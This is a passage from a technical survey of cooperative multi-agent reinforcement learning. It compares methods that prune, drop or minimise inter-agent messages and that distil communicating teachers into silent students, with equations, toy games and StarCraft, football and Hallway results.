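A pruning loss pushes the weights in that direction. With $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the distribution that puts all the weight on agent $i$, Zhou and colleagues write it as

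$$L_p = \sum_i D_{KL}(c_i \,\|\, \mathbf{e}_i).$$

As written, this is infinite whenever a teammate has any weight, because $\mathbf{e}_i$ gives teammates a probability of zero. A working version has to replace the zeros with small numbers or swap the two distributions. Swapping them gives $-\log c_{ii}$ for each agent, which is about 2.1 when the agent spreads its attention evenly over eight units and 0.01 when it puts 99% of its attention on itself.

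For about the first three quarters of StarCraft training, the team communicates freely and the pruning loss is off. Zhou and colleagues then add the pruning loss and keep the ordinary loss on, so the policies can keep adapting as the messages fade. In football, where pruning was harder, they started it after about three fifths of training.

They applied CADP to four base methods, with five runs each. The table gives average win rates without CADP and then with it. The CADP teams played without communicating.

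| Base method | 5 marines v 6 | 6 Zealots v 24 Zerglings | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 54%, 66% | 65%, 72% | 25%, 85% |
| QMIX | 43%, 68% | 70%, 84% | 24%, 93% |
| QPLEX | 57%, 73% | 20%, 37% | 8%, 96% |
| MAPPO | 85%, 97% | 96%, 98% | 35%, 90% |

Every entry improved, most of all in the last battle, where the enemy has an extra Zealot. The distillation methods did less well in that battle in the same tests, as CTDS students won it 57% of the time and IGM-DA students 18%.

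Throughout training, Zhou and colleagues also tested a copy of the team that did not communicate, in which each agent used $m_i$ in place of $z_i$. Its win rate was near zero until pruning began, then rose quickly to nearly that of the communicating team.

Recordings of the last battle show that after 3 million training steps, the communicating team sent one Zealot to lure away five enemy Zealots, destroyed the rest of the enemy in the meantime, and then dealt with the five. The silent copy tried something similar, but its decoy died quickly and its main force failed to attack effectively. After another half a million steps with pruning, both versions carried out the plan.

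The final scores of the two versions, 94% and 93%, are weak evidence of how much messages help, because pruning had by then brought the communicating team's attention close to $\mathbf{e}_i$ and made the two teams almost identical. The similar scores confirm only that pruning had finished. In one football scenario, pruning hadn't quite finished, and the two versions had win rates of 64% and 56%.

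### Why a removed channel can help

Like reconstruction, messages in training can't raise the best return that separate agents can reach. If a TACO or CADP team that no longer communicates does better than a team with equally capable networks that trained without messages, the messages must have made a good policy easier to find.

A small game shows how this can happen. One unit either runs as a decoy or fights, and its partner either holds back or fights. The team earns:

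| | Partner holds back | Partner fights |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy runs | 10 | −5 |
| Decoy fights | −2 | 0 |

Suppose each unit at first fights 90% of the time. Holding back then earns the partner $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ on average, while fighting earns it $-0.5$, so it learns to fight. Running earns the decoy $-3.5$ on average, while fighting earns it $-0.2$, so it learns to fight too. The team ends up with 0 instead of the 10 it would get if the decoy ran and the partner held back.

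If a message shows the partner whether the decoy is about to run, the partner can learn to hold back when the decoy runs and to fight when the decoy fights. Running is then worth 10 to the decoy, so it learns to run every time. The team needed the message to find this plan, but the message is now always the same and carries no information, so the team can drop it without losing anything.

The clearest evidence that real gains can arise this way comes from football. In the version that Zhou and colleagues used, each player's observation contains as much information as the full state, so messages computed from it can't add any hidden information. CADP still raised QMIX's win rate from 58% to 79% with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, and from 24% to 56% in a counterattack. CTDS students, whose teacher also had no extra information, won 58% and 33% in the same two scenarios.

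The StarCraft results are also consistent with this. In the battle against three Stalkers and six Zealots, plain QMIX had an average win rate of 24% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Those figures are possible only if at least one run had a win rate of about two-thirds or higher, so ordinary training did find a good policy that didn't need communication at least once. With CADP, the runs succeeded reliably, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

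The comparison with plain QMIX does not show how much CADP's messages help, because CADP also adds layers to each agent's network. Those layers may help on their own, as the extra layers in SIDIFF did even without a reconstructed state. It is also unclear how long the agents need to communicate freely, because final performance barely changed when Zhou and colleagues started pruning at different times, from the first step to 3.5 million steps into a 4-million-step run.

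### A fading message can still carry a fact

Messages that carry hidden facts are another matter. In the game where only agent 1 sees a coin, let the message be $v = +1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Agent 2 knows nothing about the coin, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is $\hat{v} = 0$, and TACO's mixture is

$$\bar{v} = (1 - \alpha)\,v.$$

At $\alpha = 0.99$, agent 2 receives $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. The sign still identifies the coin, so a network with large enough weights could guess correctly every time. At $\alpha = 1$, agent 2 is right half the time. The reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this drop, because it can shrink the message without removing its information.

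Trained networks may stop using a faint signal earlier. But a team's win rate late in a fade doesn't show how it will perform with the channel completely off, so developers need to test that directly. The same applies in CADP when the attention weight on a teammate is 0.01, which is why the tests of its copy that doesn't communicate are useful.

*From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* acknowledges that TACO may fail when the agents' observations or histories are unrelated, as they are in the coin game. No schedule for removing the communication channel can help in that case, because an estimate that an agent computes from its local history contains no information beyond that history.

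### Dropping messages at random

Message dropout removes a message completely instead of shrinking it. In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) trained agents that send each other their raw observations. For each training example, the method independently zeroes each teammate's entire message with probability $p$, but never drops the agent's own observation. After training, the agent receives all the messages and multiplies the weights attached to them by $1 - p$, so that their total influence matches its average in training.

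With $n$ agents, each network trains on $2^{n-1}$ combinations of present and missing messages, including the one where no messages arrive. Kim and colleagues tested this on a pursuit game in which six or eight agents surround moving targets on a grid and each agent sees only three cells in every direction. A dropout rate of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, beating both full communication and none. With eight agents, full communication without dropout was worse than no communication, because the input was too large to learn from.

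When half the communication links were broken after training, agents trained with dropout still caught more targets than agents that had never communicated. With every link broken, they caught fewer than the agents that had never communicated, but still more than agents trained with full communication.

The dropout rate probably explains this result. With six agents and $p = 0.2$, an agent loses all five incoming messages with probability $0.2^5$, or about once in 3,000 examples. With eight agents, an agent loses all its messages about once in 78,000 examples. Because agents rarely practise without any messages, dropout at a low fixed rate prepares them for an unreliable channel but not for losing it completely.

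Kim and colleagues also applied dropout to the inputs of MADDPG's central critic, which improved results in a task where agents catch food together. MADDPG uses this critic only in training, so the agents needed no replacement for it afterward.

### When removal is exact

In one special case, agents can give up the communication channel after training with no loss. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) studies the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The rules allow only limited hints, so good players also infer meaning from their teammates' actions.

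Exploration makes this hard to learn. An agent in training usually takes its greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, but with probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random. Suppose a player has 20 possible actions, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the player's greedy policy gives a certain hint only for the 5% of hands that call for it. A teammate who sees the hint should believe that the hand is one of these with probability

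$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.905}{0.05 \times 0.905 + 0.95 \times 0.005} = 0.905.$$

Without exploration, the probability would be 1. At a higher $\epsilon$, the hint would be even less informative, so the teammate would gain less from learning to respond to it.

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) lets agents explore without obscuring what their actions signal to teammates. At each training step, an agent computes its greedy action but may take a random one instead. Its teammates receive the greedy action as an extra input at the next step, so they can learn what a deliberate choice means even when the agent did something else.

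After training, the developers set $\epsilon$ to 0, so each agent always takes its greedy action. Its teammates see that action as part of the game and copy it into the extra input, which therefore contains exactly what the training channel would have sent. This requires agents to observe each other's actions. Where they see only the effects, Hu and Foerster suggest training a model to infer the action, but any errors it made would cause the input to differ from what the channel would have sent.

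"Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" first tests its method, SAD, on a small game with two players, each holding one of two cards. The first player acts, and the second sees that action but not the first player's card. Players can score 8 without communicating and 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5, and also showing the second player the first player's greedy action during training raised this to 9.97.

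The gains in Hanabi were smaller. The table compares VDN with and without the greedy-action input. Results are averaged over 13 runs, and each pair shows the mean score out of 25 and the share of perfect games.

| Players | VDN | With SAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83, 45.0% | 23.87, 47.9% |
| 3 | 23.71, 41.2% | 23.69, 41.1% |
| 4 | 23.03, 23.6% | 23.27, 29.4% |
| 5 | 21.18, 2.3% | 22.06, 7.2% |

SAD made no difference with three players and helped most with five. The scores were the highest that learned agents had reached at the time, but hand-written strategies that encode information for all teammates in a single hint scored much higher with three or more players.

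### Sending less

Other methods keep the channel but try to send less over it. NDQ, from *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (2019), lets agents act mostly on their own histories and receive messages from a few teammates at certain steps. Training rewards messages that reduce the receiver's uncertainty about its action values, and the method drops the others.

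NDQ also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every message, so shrinking a message destroys information. If agent 1 sent $+1$ or $-1$ for the coin, agent 2 could guess the result correctly 84% of the time. If the message shrank to $\pm 0.1$, this would fall to 54%.

A team that has learned to send few messages may still depend heavily on those few. Zhou and colleagues trained NDQ with messages and then removed them all. With five marines against six, NDQ won 38% of battles, compared with 43% for plain QMIX, which had never communicated. With six Zealots, NDQ won 42% and QMIX 70%. Against three Stalkers and six Zealots, NDQ won none and QMIX 24%.

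A more recent method measures what each message is worth to the team. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, argue that a message can change what the receiver does without improving the result, so the information it carries is the wrong thing to measure. Their method has three stages:

1. The team trains for 2 million steps with unlimited messages.
2. For 0.5 million steps, a new network learns to predict the value of each message.
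3. For 1.5 million steps, the agents learn to stop sending the messages with low values.

The value of agent $i$'s message is

$$\Delta Q_i = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}),$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action if the teammates choose again without that message. The third stage minimises

$$L = \sum_{i \in \text{low}} \lVert m_i \rVert_1 + \beta \sum_i (Q_i^* - Q_i)^2.$$

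The first term sums the absolute values of the numbers in the low-value messages and tends to push them to exactly zero. The second keeps each agent's action values close to $Q_i^*$, its values before the reduction began. The second term also helps prevent the loss of duplicated information. If two agents report the same enemy, neither message adds value while the other still arrives, but silencing both would change the receivers' action values, which the second term penalises.

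Across ten tasks, MUTE reduced the share of messages sent to between 1% and 23%. On three of them, Zuo and colleagues also trained a team for the same total of 4 million steps, but this team kept sending nearly all its messages. Each pair in the table gives the win rate and the share of messages sent.

| Task | Unlimited messages | MUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 100%, 100% | 97%, 2% |
| 1 Overseer, 10 Banelings v 1 Roach | 87%, 97% | 77%, 6% |
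| 1 Overseer, 2 Roaches v 4 | 86%, 98% | 81%, 23% |

In Hallway, four agents in corridors of different lengths must reach the end at the same moment, and each sees only its own position. MUTE removed 98% of the messages there with little loss in performance. In the Baneling battle, performance fell by 10 points with MUTE, though part of that drop may come from stopping ordinary training halfway.

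A stricter threshold silenced some teams completely. In the Baneling battle, the share of messages fell from 8% to zero and the win rate from 74% to 39%. The Banelings probably needed reports from the Overseer, a scout that can't attack. In a SMACv2 battle between Zerg teams, the share fell from 3% to zero, but the win rate only fell from 55% to 54%. The effect of removing the last few per cent of messages depends on whether they contain facts that the receivers can't get otherwise.

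Zuo and colleagues' results also suggest that reducing communication too early can hurt performance. In the Baneling battle, penalising messages from the beginning of training gave a win rate of 44% with 9% of messages, compared with MUTE's 77% with 6%. When MUTE began reducing messages after only 0.5 million steps of free communication, with the same total budget, its win rate was 25%. CADP hardly suffered from an early start, which may be because its loss lets agents keep learning from reward during pruning. MUTE's loss ties agents to the action values they had when reduction began, so a team that is still weak at that point stays weak.

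### The case for keeping the channel

Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, argue that agents should have the same communication channel in training and in use. They object that policies trained with global information and then deployed without communication face a mismatch that can make them fragile when views are restricted or the network of teammates changes. Training with global information also requires every agent to reach a central computer, which may be impossible for robots that learn in the field.

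The first objection applies directly to policies that receive messages or the state, such as those in TACO before the fade. Shaik and colleagues use MAPPO as a main example, but the objection applies less to it because its policies lose no inputs at deployment.

In DG-MAPPO, which uses no central computer, each agent exchanges feature vectors with the teammates in range and combines them using attention. Repeating the exchange lets information travel further, one hop at a time. Each agent trains its own policy and critic on the result, using the shared reward, and neighbours average the parameters of their attention networks.

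DG-MAPPO won 98.9% of battles on MMM2, compared with 81.8% for MAPPO. Against three Stalkers and six Zealots, DG-MAPPO won 91.9% and MAPPO won 84.3%. The two were level with five marines against six, and MAPPO was ahead with 25 marines on each side, winning 100% to DG-MAPPO's 95.3%. Shaik and colleagues took the MAPPO figures from earlier papers. Their method also had an advantage in the comparison, because its agents communicate throughout the battle and MAPPO's don't.

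The DG-MAPPO paper does not compare its method with teams that communicated only in training. CADP's MAPPO team, which played without communicating, won 90% of its battles against three Stalkers and six Zealots. That is close to DG-MAPPO's result, though the training set-ups differed, so continuing to communicate after training has no clear advantage in that battle. The case for it is stronger in tasks like the Baneling battle, where playing without communication halved the win rate, and for teams that will have working links in use anyway.

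This approach requires agents to communicate continually. If ten agents each sent a vector of 128 numbers to five neighbours, every hop would carry 6,400 numbers at every step. Short links use much less energy than long ones, since transmission energy grows with the second to fourth power of the distance. A few hops seem to be enough. With sight and communication range cut to 4, DG-MAPPO won 90.6% of battles on MMM2 with one hop and 93.1% with ten. With six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, it won 77.1% with one hop, 83.7% with three and 83.8% with six.

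## Can a silent copy be trained alongside agents that still communicate?

TACO and CADP both start with a team that communicates and gradually remove its need for messages. Another option is to let that team keep its channel and train a second set of policies beside it that never receive messages. *MACTAS* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a training procedure called DDCA to produce these silent students alongside a communicating teacher called POTIE, and only the students are deployed.

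CTDS also trains its teacher and students at the same time, but its students, unlike those in DDCA, do not affect what the teacher learns.

### A teacher that shares its memories

Each agent in POTIE has a recurrent network that condenses its local history into a list of 64 numbers, $u_i$. A transformer takes in the lists from all the agents and returns an adjustment for each one. With a single, simplified layer, the result is

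$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W u_j,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and reflect how relevant agent $j$'s memory is to agent $i$. The agent computes its action values from $\tilde{u}_i$, and QMIX's mixing network combines the values as usual. On the hardest StarCraft maps, the transformer has three layers.

CADP's agents compute their messages from their current observations. POTIE's agents share what they remember, so a unit can use the position of an enemy that a teammate saw ten steps ago and has since lost sight of. This makes POTIE a strong teacher. It beat plain QMIX on all nine tasks in the main comparison, and with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots it won 84.8% of games, compared with 18.1% for QMIX. But its choices may depend on anything any agent has ever seen, which can make them hard to copy.

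### Copying the teacher's best actions

DDCA gives each agent a second recurrent network that reads only the agent's own history. The teacher's best action for agent $i$ is $a_i^* = \arg\max_a Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a)$, and the student learns to predict it with the loss used in behaviour cloning, also called cross-entropy. Here, though, the teacher is still learning while the students copy it. Training repeats four steps:

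1. The team plays, with either the teacher or the silent students choosing its actions, and the episodes go into a store.
2. For a sample of stored episodes, the current teacher works out its best action for each agent at each step.
3. The students adjust their networks to make those actions more likely.
4. The teacher adjusts its action values towards targets that partly assume the students will act next.

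The students never learn from reward directly, so they can only be as good as the advice they get. DDCA therefore corrects ordinary distillation in two places, steps 1 and 4, to make that advice suitable for agents that receive no messages.

### Planning for silent successors

The data correction changes who plays. At each step, the whole team follows the teacher with probability $p_t$ and the silent policies otherwise, except that individual agents sometimes explore at random. The probability declines exponentially. A decline from 1 to $\epsilon_s$ over $T_s$ training steps has the form

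$$p_t = \epsilon_s^{\,t/T_s}.$$

For StarCraft, Wojtala and colleagues set $\epsilon_s$ to 1% and $T_s$ to 72% of training. On this schedule, the silent policies choose more than half of the moves after 11% of training and 90% of them after 36%.

As in DAgger, the students get advice about situations they reached themselves. The teacher also practises in those situations, so it learns what to do after a silent agent's mistake. But this alone need not change what the teacher aims for. The usual Q-learning target is calculated as if the best action comes next, no matter who gathered the data, so with a perfect value function and enough data, the teacher would end up with the same plan as before.

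The target correction changes that assumption. The teacher's value target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ contains the histories at the next step. For each agent separately, a coin toss decides whether the next action $a_i'$ is the teacher's favourite or the silent student's. The teacher therefore learns lower values for plans that the silent students tend to spoil.

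Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 8 or a shortcut. The shortcut leads to a junction where the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong turn nothing, and only a message can tell the robot which turn is correct. An ordinary teacher values the shortcut at 10 and takes it. Its silent copy has to guess at the junction and earns 5 on average. With the correction, the teacher values the shortcut at $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 = 7.5$ and chooses the safe route, which the silent copy can imitate.

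The correction is only partial. If the safe route were worth 7, the teacher would still choose the shortcut, although the silent robot would do better on the safe route. Also, because each agent's coin is tossed separately, few targets describe a completely silent team. With three agents, the silent students choose all the next actions in one target out of eight, and with ten agents, in about one out of a thousand.

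The correction also lets the teacher base its current decision on facts hidden from the student. In the hidden-coin game, POTIE would give agent 2 the result of the coin flip, so the teacher would choose correctly, but the student would still be right only half the time.

### An appointment instead of a message

Hallway is a useful test of DDCA because agents can play it well without messages, even though it seems to require them. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* introduced the task with two agents, each starting at a random cell in its own four-cell corridor. An agent sees its own position and can move left, move right or stay still. The team wins if the agents enter a common goal cell at the same time. If one arrives early, the episode ends without a reward. The step limit is the length of the longest corridor plus ten. Wojtala and colleagues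 use three agents in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells.

The communicating agents in the original experiment each learned to walk to the cell next to the goal, report that they were ready and step in together once the last one arrived. Plain QMIX lost about half of its games.

*Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) concluded that Hallway requires frequent communication, because QMIX failed on it.

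But the agents can also win every game without communicating by always arriving at step 10. An agent that starts $d$ cells from the goal waits for $10 - d$ steps and then walks there. It needs only its own position and the step count, both of which are in its local history.

This plan fits the rules as long as agents can wait. The original rules and those in *M2I2* (2025), which uses four agents, include an action for staying put. Wojtala and colleagues mention only moves to the left and right, but their version must allow waiting in some form, because POTIE won 96.1% of games. Without waiting, agents at even distances could arrive only on even steps and agents at odd distances only on odd steps, so three quarters of random starts would be unwinnable. The original formula allows 20 steps when the longest corridor has 10 cells, so the time limit isn't a problem either.

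Both plans can win every game with messages, but only the appointment still works when silent students copy it. Suppose the students copy the teacher that waits for everyone to report, and each student takes the teacher's most frequent action given that student's own history. The agent in the longest corridor usually steps into the goal as soon as it can, because it is usually the last to arrive. The agent in the shortest corridor waits until step 9 or 10, because the teacher usually waits at every earlier step. If all starting cells are equally likely, the three agents arrive together in about 8% of games at best.

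To do better, the teacher has to change its plan, and the data correction probably helps it do so because of a weakness in QMIX. For example, two agents may both be next to the goal at step 6. Entering together earns 1, entering alone earns 0, and waiting together is worth 0.9 if the silent agents will probably keep an appointment to enter at step 10. QMIX cannot represent such payoffs, so its estimates depend on how often each action appears in the data. If the local scores are added together, entering scores higher only when the other agent enters more than 47% of the time. As more of the data comes from silent agents that rarely enter at step 6, the teacher's estimates shift towards waiting for the appointment.

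### How well did the silent team do?

Wojtala and colleagues report an almost perfect score on Hallway, but the average in their table is 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points over five runs, so at least one run must have averaged below 60%. The table uses smoothed win rates, which may explain part of the difference. Even 80.4% is far above the scores of QMIX and CADP, and it shows that a learned team can do well on Hallway without messages.

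The score depends on how often the teacher acts, both in play and in the value targets. The best schedule for Hallway took 60% of training to lower the teacher's share of play to 5%. The StarCraft schedule solved the task in four of five runs, and several others solved it in three. A schedule that repeatedly lowered the teacher's share from 100% to 0% and then reset it also worked well. The team solved Hallway only when the teacher chose at least 20% of the next actions in the value targets, and 50% worked best. With a smaller share, the teacher's values probably depend too much on students that have not yet learned anything useful.

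The table gives average win rates over five runs. Only POTIE's agents communicate during the tests.

| Task | QMIX | CADP | DDCA | POTIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 9.7% | 12.4% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | 56.2% | 79.0% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 18.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 84.8% |
| Zerg, 10 v 11 (SMACv2) | 24.5% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 34.8% |

The battle with six Hydralisks is the only one where DDCA has no clear lead over CADP. DDCA's average is higher, but its standard deviation is 32.4 points, compared with 7.5 for CADP, and at least one DDCA run must have won about 40% of battles or fewer. Wojtala and colleagues call the two results similar. CADP may be the safer choice in that battle for a developer who can train only once.

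On the SMACv2 map, DDCA's win rate was nearly double CADP's, but CADP did worse than plain QMIX there. DDCA beat QMIX by 3.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either method. POTIE's higher score suggests that messages help on this map and that the silent students recovered only about a third of the benefit.

With Stalkers and Zealots, the silent team had a higher average than POTIE. The POTIE figures come from teams trained separately, without the two corrections, so the higher average doesn't mean that the students outplayed their own teacher. For the same reason, dividing one column by the other does not give a true retention ratio.

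The Hallway comparison also favours DDCA because Wojtala and colleagues tuned DDCA on Hallway itself, but tuned the start of CADP's pruning on two SMACv2 maps. The best value there was zero, so CADP's agents were under pressure from the first training step to ignore messages. Starting that early may be a poor choice for a task in which messages help a team find its first wins.

### Which parts make the difference?

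Wojtala and colleagues measured how often the students chose the same actions as their teacher, both agent by agent and for the team as a whole. DDCA gave the highest agreement on both measures. Team agreement is the stricter test. If each of ten agents independently agrees with the teacher 95% of the time, the whole team agrees about 60% of the time.

High agreement does not guarantee good play, because a teacher could become easier to copy by playing worse. In the shortcut example, the corrected teacher gives up a route worth 10 for one worth 8. Agreement is therefore informative only alongside the students' win rates.

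On some tasks, plain cross-entropy distillation was enough to match the communicating team without the corrections. This is expected when the agents' own histories already contain most of the information the teacher uses. Hallway is different because a successful teacher can easily settle on a plan that silent agents cannot follow.

Wojtala and colleagues tested two alternatives to cross-entropy. One was squared error on action values, which Zhao and colleagues use in CTDS, and the other was CTPDE, a distillation method that Pei and colleagues published in 2025. The choice of loss could matter in Hallway, where, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a win five steps away is worth 0.951 and a win six steps away is worth 0.941. An error of only 0.01 in a student's estimated action values can therefore make it wait when it should walk. The team then loses the game, but the squared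 error is only 0.0001, whereas cross-entropy penalises the wrong choice directly.

Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness when some mistakes are much worse than others. In the earlier ambush example, copying the teacher's most frequent action worked much worse than copying its values. The target correction would not fix this, because the ambush affects the reward for the current action.

### During training or afterwards?

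Chen and colleagues argue for distilling after the teacher has finished training, as PTDE does, because until then the teacher keeps changing and some of the stored data is out of date. MAPPO avoids the second problem because it trains on fresh data. Chen and colleagues also found that distillation takes time. In one battle, the student's loss kept falling noticeably for almost 30,000 training steps, each on a batch of 1,000 examples, and its win rate rose as the loss fell.

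These objections apply less strongly to DDCA. The current teacher relabels the stored episodes each time, so the labels are up to date even though the episodes may be old. The labels can still change as the teacher learns, but the best action may stay the same while the values behind it drift. In that case, a student that copies only the best action has a steadier target than one that copies values or internal features.

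Wojtala and colleagues argue for distilling during training because the teacher can then adapt to its students. If a teacher in Hallway has finished training and waits for every agent to report, training a student on its decisions afterwards can't change the teacher's strategy to acting at a prearranged time.

The experiments do not settle the dispute, because they change more than the timing. Chen and colleagues compared PTDE with CTDS on the same battles and with the same base method, QMIX, but the students copied different things and PTDE's teacher was stronger before distillation began. Wojtala and colleagues compared offline with online distillation more directly, but neither of DDCA's corrections can influence a teacher that has finished training, so comparing full DDCA with an offline student tests timing and adaptation together. Testing timing alone would require training online students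 with both corrections switched off.

Zuo and colleagues give a related reason for waiting. In a preliminary experiment with one Overseer and two Roaches against four Reapers, they trained teams for a million steps at different communication rates, and teams that communicated less performed worse. They concluded that a team should first learn with unlimited messages and cut them later. DDCA avoids part of this problem because its teacher keeps the full channel throughout. But early distillation still hinders the teacher somewhat, because it has to learn from the moves of students that are not yet competent.

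A compromise is to train the teacher first and then let it adapt. *Interactive Distillation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Altundas and Gombolay, 2026) does this with a method called HINT. In HINT's teacher, a central coordinator gives each agent a subgoal, and a lower-level policy chooses the agent's actions. Once the teacher is trained, the students play the first part of an episode, and the teacher takes over at a random step and finishes it. The coordinator learns from both parts, with a correction for the moves it did not choose, while the lower-level policy stays fixed.

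Cho and colleagues found that as the task and the team grow, students reach situations less like those the teacher reaches. HINT raised success rates by 60% to 165% over competing methods in a firefighting task and a combat task. But its students still exchange messages after training, so these results don't show how well it would work for silent agents.

HINT's teacher also adapts differently from DDCA's. Once it takes over, it stays in control until the end of the episode, so it learns to recover from the students' mistakes. DDCA's teacher has to account for the students acting again at the next step, which gives it a reason to avoid plans they cannot finish.

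HINT also filters the teacher's advice. It simulates the rest of the episode with the teacher in control and adds an action to the training data only if the teacher succeeds. This removes bad advice from situations the teacher can't handle, but keeps good advice that depends on information the student will never have.

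## Can the central controller be kept within what the agents can copy?

DDCA influences its teacher only indirectly, by lowering the value of plans that tend to fail when students carry them out without communicating. Other methods limit the teacher's policy itself. Throughout training, they keep it close to what separate agents can carry out, so that little needs correcting when the students take over. The limit has to cover both the correlation gap, which comes from joint random choices, and the information gap, which comes from facts the students cannot infer.

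### Controllers that choose in turn

The team methods in this section use a central controller that picks actions one agent at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones:

$$\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, show why choosing in turn helps a team learn. In one of their games, two agents each pick one of three actions. The reward is 10 if both pick the first, 5 if both pick the second, 1 if both pick the third and −30 if they differ. If both have learned to pick the second and each now tries the first 1% of the time, it nearly always does so alone, and the average reward falls from 5 to 4.31. Agents that learn by small improvements therefore keep picking the second action. If the second agent can see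 the first one's choice and match it, trying the first action 1% of the time raises the average to 5.05, and the team can go on to reach 10.

The framework treats the team as a single agent that makes $n$ decisions per step and receives the reward after the last one, so any single-agent algorithm can train the controller. Ye and colleagues prove that if the algorithm finds an optimal policy for the single-agent problem, the separate policies they extract from it are optimal for the team. But episodes become $n$ times as long, which can slow some algorithms.

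The extraction removes all randomness. Each agent works out the first agent's most probable action, then the second agent's most probable reply to it, and so on until its own turn. In the game where three numbers must add up to 10, a controller that opens with 3 or 4 at random becomes a fixed plan such as 4, 3, 3, as long as all the agents break ties the same way. This closes the correlation gap, but every agent must see the full state to do the calculation.

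For agents with partial views, Ye and colleagues instead use ordinary distillation, which minimises the KL divergence from the controller to the product of the students' policies. This brings both gaps back in principle, and the guarantee no longer applies. Still, the copies performed about as well as the controller in StarCraft and Google Research Football, with three runs per method. This controller gave each agent only its own history and the earlier agents' actions, so it could rely on few facts hidden from the agents.

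MACPF, the method in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, trains the controller and the separate policies side by side. Each agent has an independent policy and a correction $b_i$, and the controller adds the two scores for every action:

$$\text{score}_i^{\text{central}}(a_i) = \text{score}_i^{\text{local}}(a_i \mid h_i) + b_i(a_i \mid h_i, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The controller acts during training, and the developers drop the corrections at deployment. The independent policies learn values from the controller's experience instead of copying how often it takes each action, so if two joint actions are equally good, the controller can pick between them at random while the independent policies settle on one.

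In a test game with two equally good joint actions, the independent policies found one of them in all five runs, while QMIX and MAPPO never did. MACPF matched or beat the best competing method in 16 of 18 StarCraft battles. In the four battles where the experimenters tracked both the independent policies and the controller, the policies matched the controller's performance throughout training.

However, MACPF does not limit the size of the corrections. A controller that relied heavily on them would gather experience of situations that independent agents rarely reach.

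### Small steps that a student can follow

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) explicitly limits how far the teacher can move from what the student can copy, at first for a single agent. The method, GPO, calls the teacher a guider and the student a learner. In each round, the guider acts with full information and improves a little, the learner copies it, and the guider then resets to the learner's policy.

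A game adapted from their paper shows what the reset achieves. There are two doors. The left door pays 2 if a hidden coin lands heads, the right door pays 1 if it lands tails, and otherwise a door pays nothing. A fully trained teacher that sees the coin always opens the door that pays. A student that copies the teacher without seeing the coin opens each door half the time and averages 0.75, although it could average 1 by always opening the left door.

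Now suppose the guider starts from the learner's 50-50 choice. It multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, the probability of going left rises from 50% to 60% on heads but falls only to 45% on tails, because the choice matters less on tails. The learner averages the two and goes left 52% of the time. The guider then resets to 52%, and after many rounds the learner always goes left. The size of each small improvement reflects how much better one door is, which the learner can't tell from a fully trained teacher that always picks the better door.

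The old problem returns when the steps are large, and with $\eta = 1$ the learner in this game stops improving once it goes left 71% of the time. This is partly due to the direction of the KL divergence. GPO's practical loss measures the divergence from the guider to the learner, so the learner averages probabilities. If it measured the divergence from the learner to the guider, the learner would average log-odds and would not stop improving early at any step size.

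Li and colleagues tested GPO on simulated robots with noisy sensors and on 15 memory tasks. It generally did better than PPO, including a version whose critic had full information. It also did better than a version without the reset, which trained the guider freely and had the learner copy it. GPO failed on a hard memory task when the limit was loose. The learner's recurrent network could not retain everything the guider was using, so the guider ended up behaving in ways the learner could never copy.

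### Guiding a whole team

Li and colleagues extended GPO to teams as Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization (MAGPO). The guider is a controller that chooses in turn, and the learners are separate policies whose product is $\pi$. Round $k$ has four steps:

1. **Collect data.** The guider $\mu_k$ controls the whole team.
2. **Improve the guider.** Its new policy is $\hat{\mu}_k(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \mu_k(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s, \mathbf{a})} / Z(s)$, where $Q$ is the value of the joint action under the current policy and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
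3. **Fit the learners.** Among all product policies, $\pi_{k+1}$ is the one with the smallest $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\mu}_k)$.
4. **Reset the guider.** Set $\mu_{k+1} = \pi_{k+1}$. This is always possible, because a controller that chooses in turn can ignore the earlier choices.

The accompanying theorem states that the learners never get worse from one round to the next:

$$V(\pi_{k+1}) \geq V(\pi_k).$$

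It applies when every agent observes the full state, the policies are tables with a separate entry for each state, and all four steps are exact.

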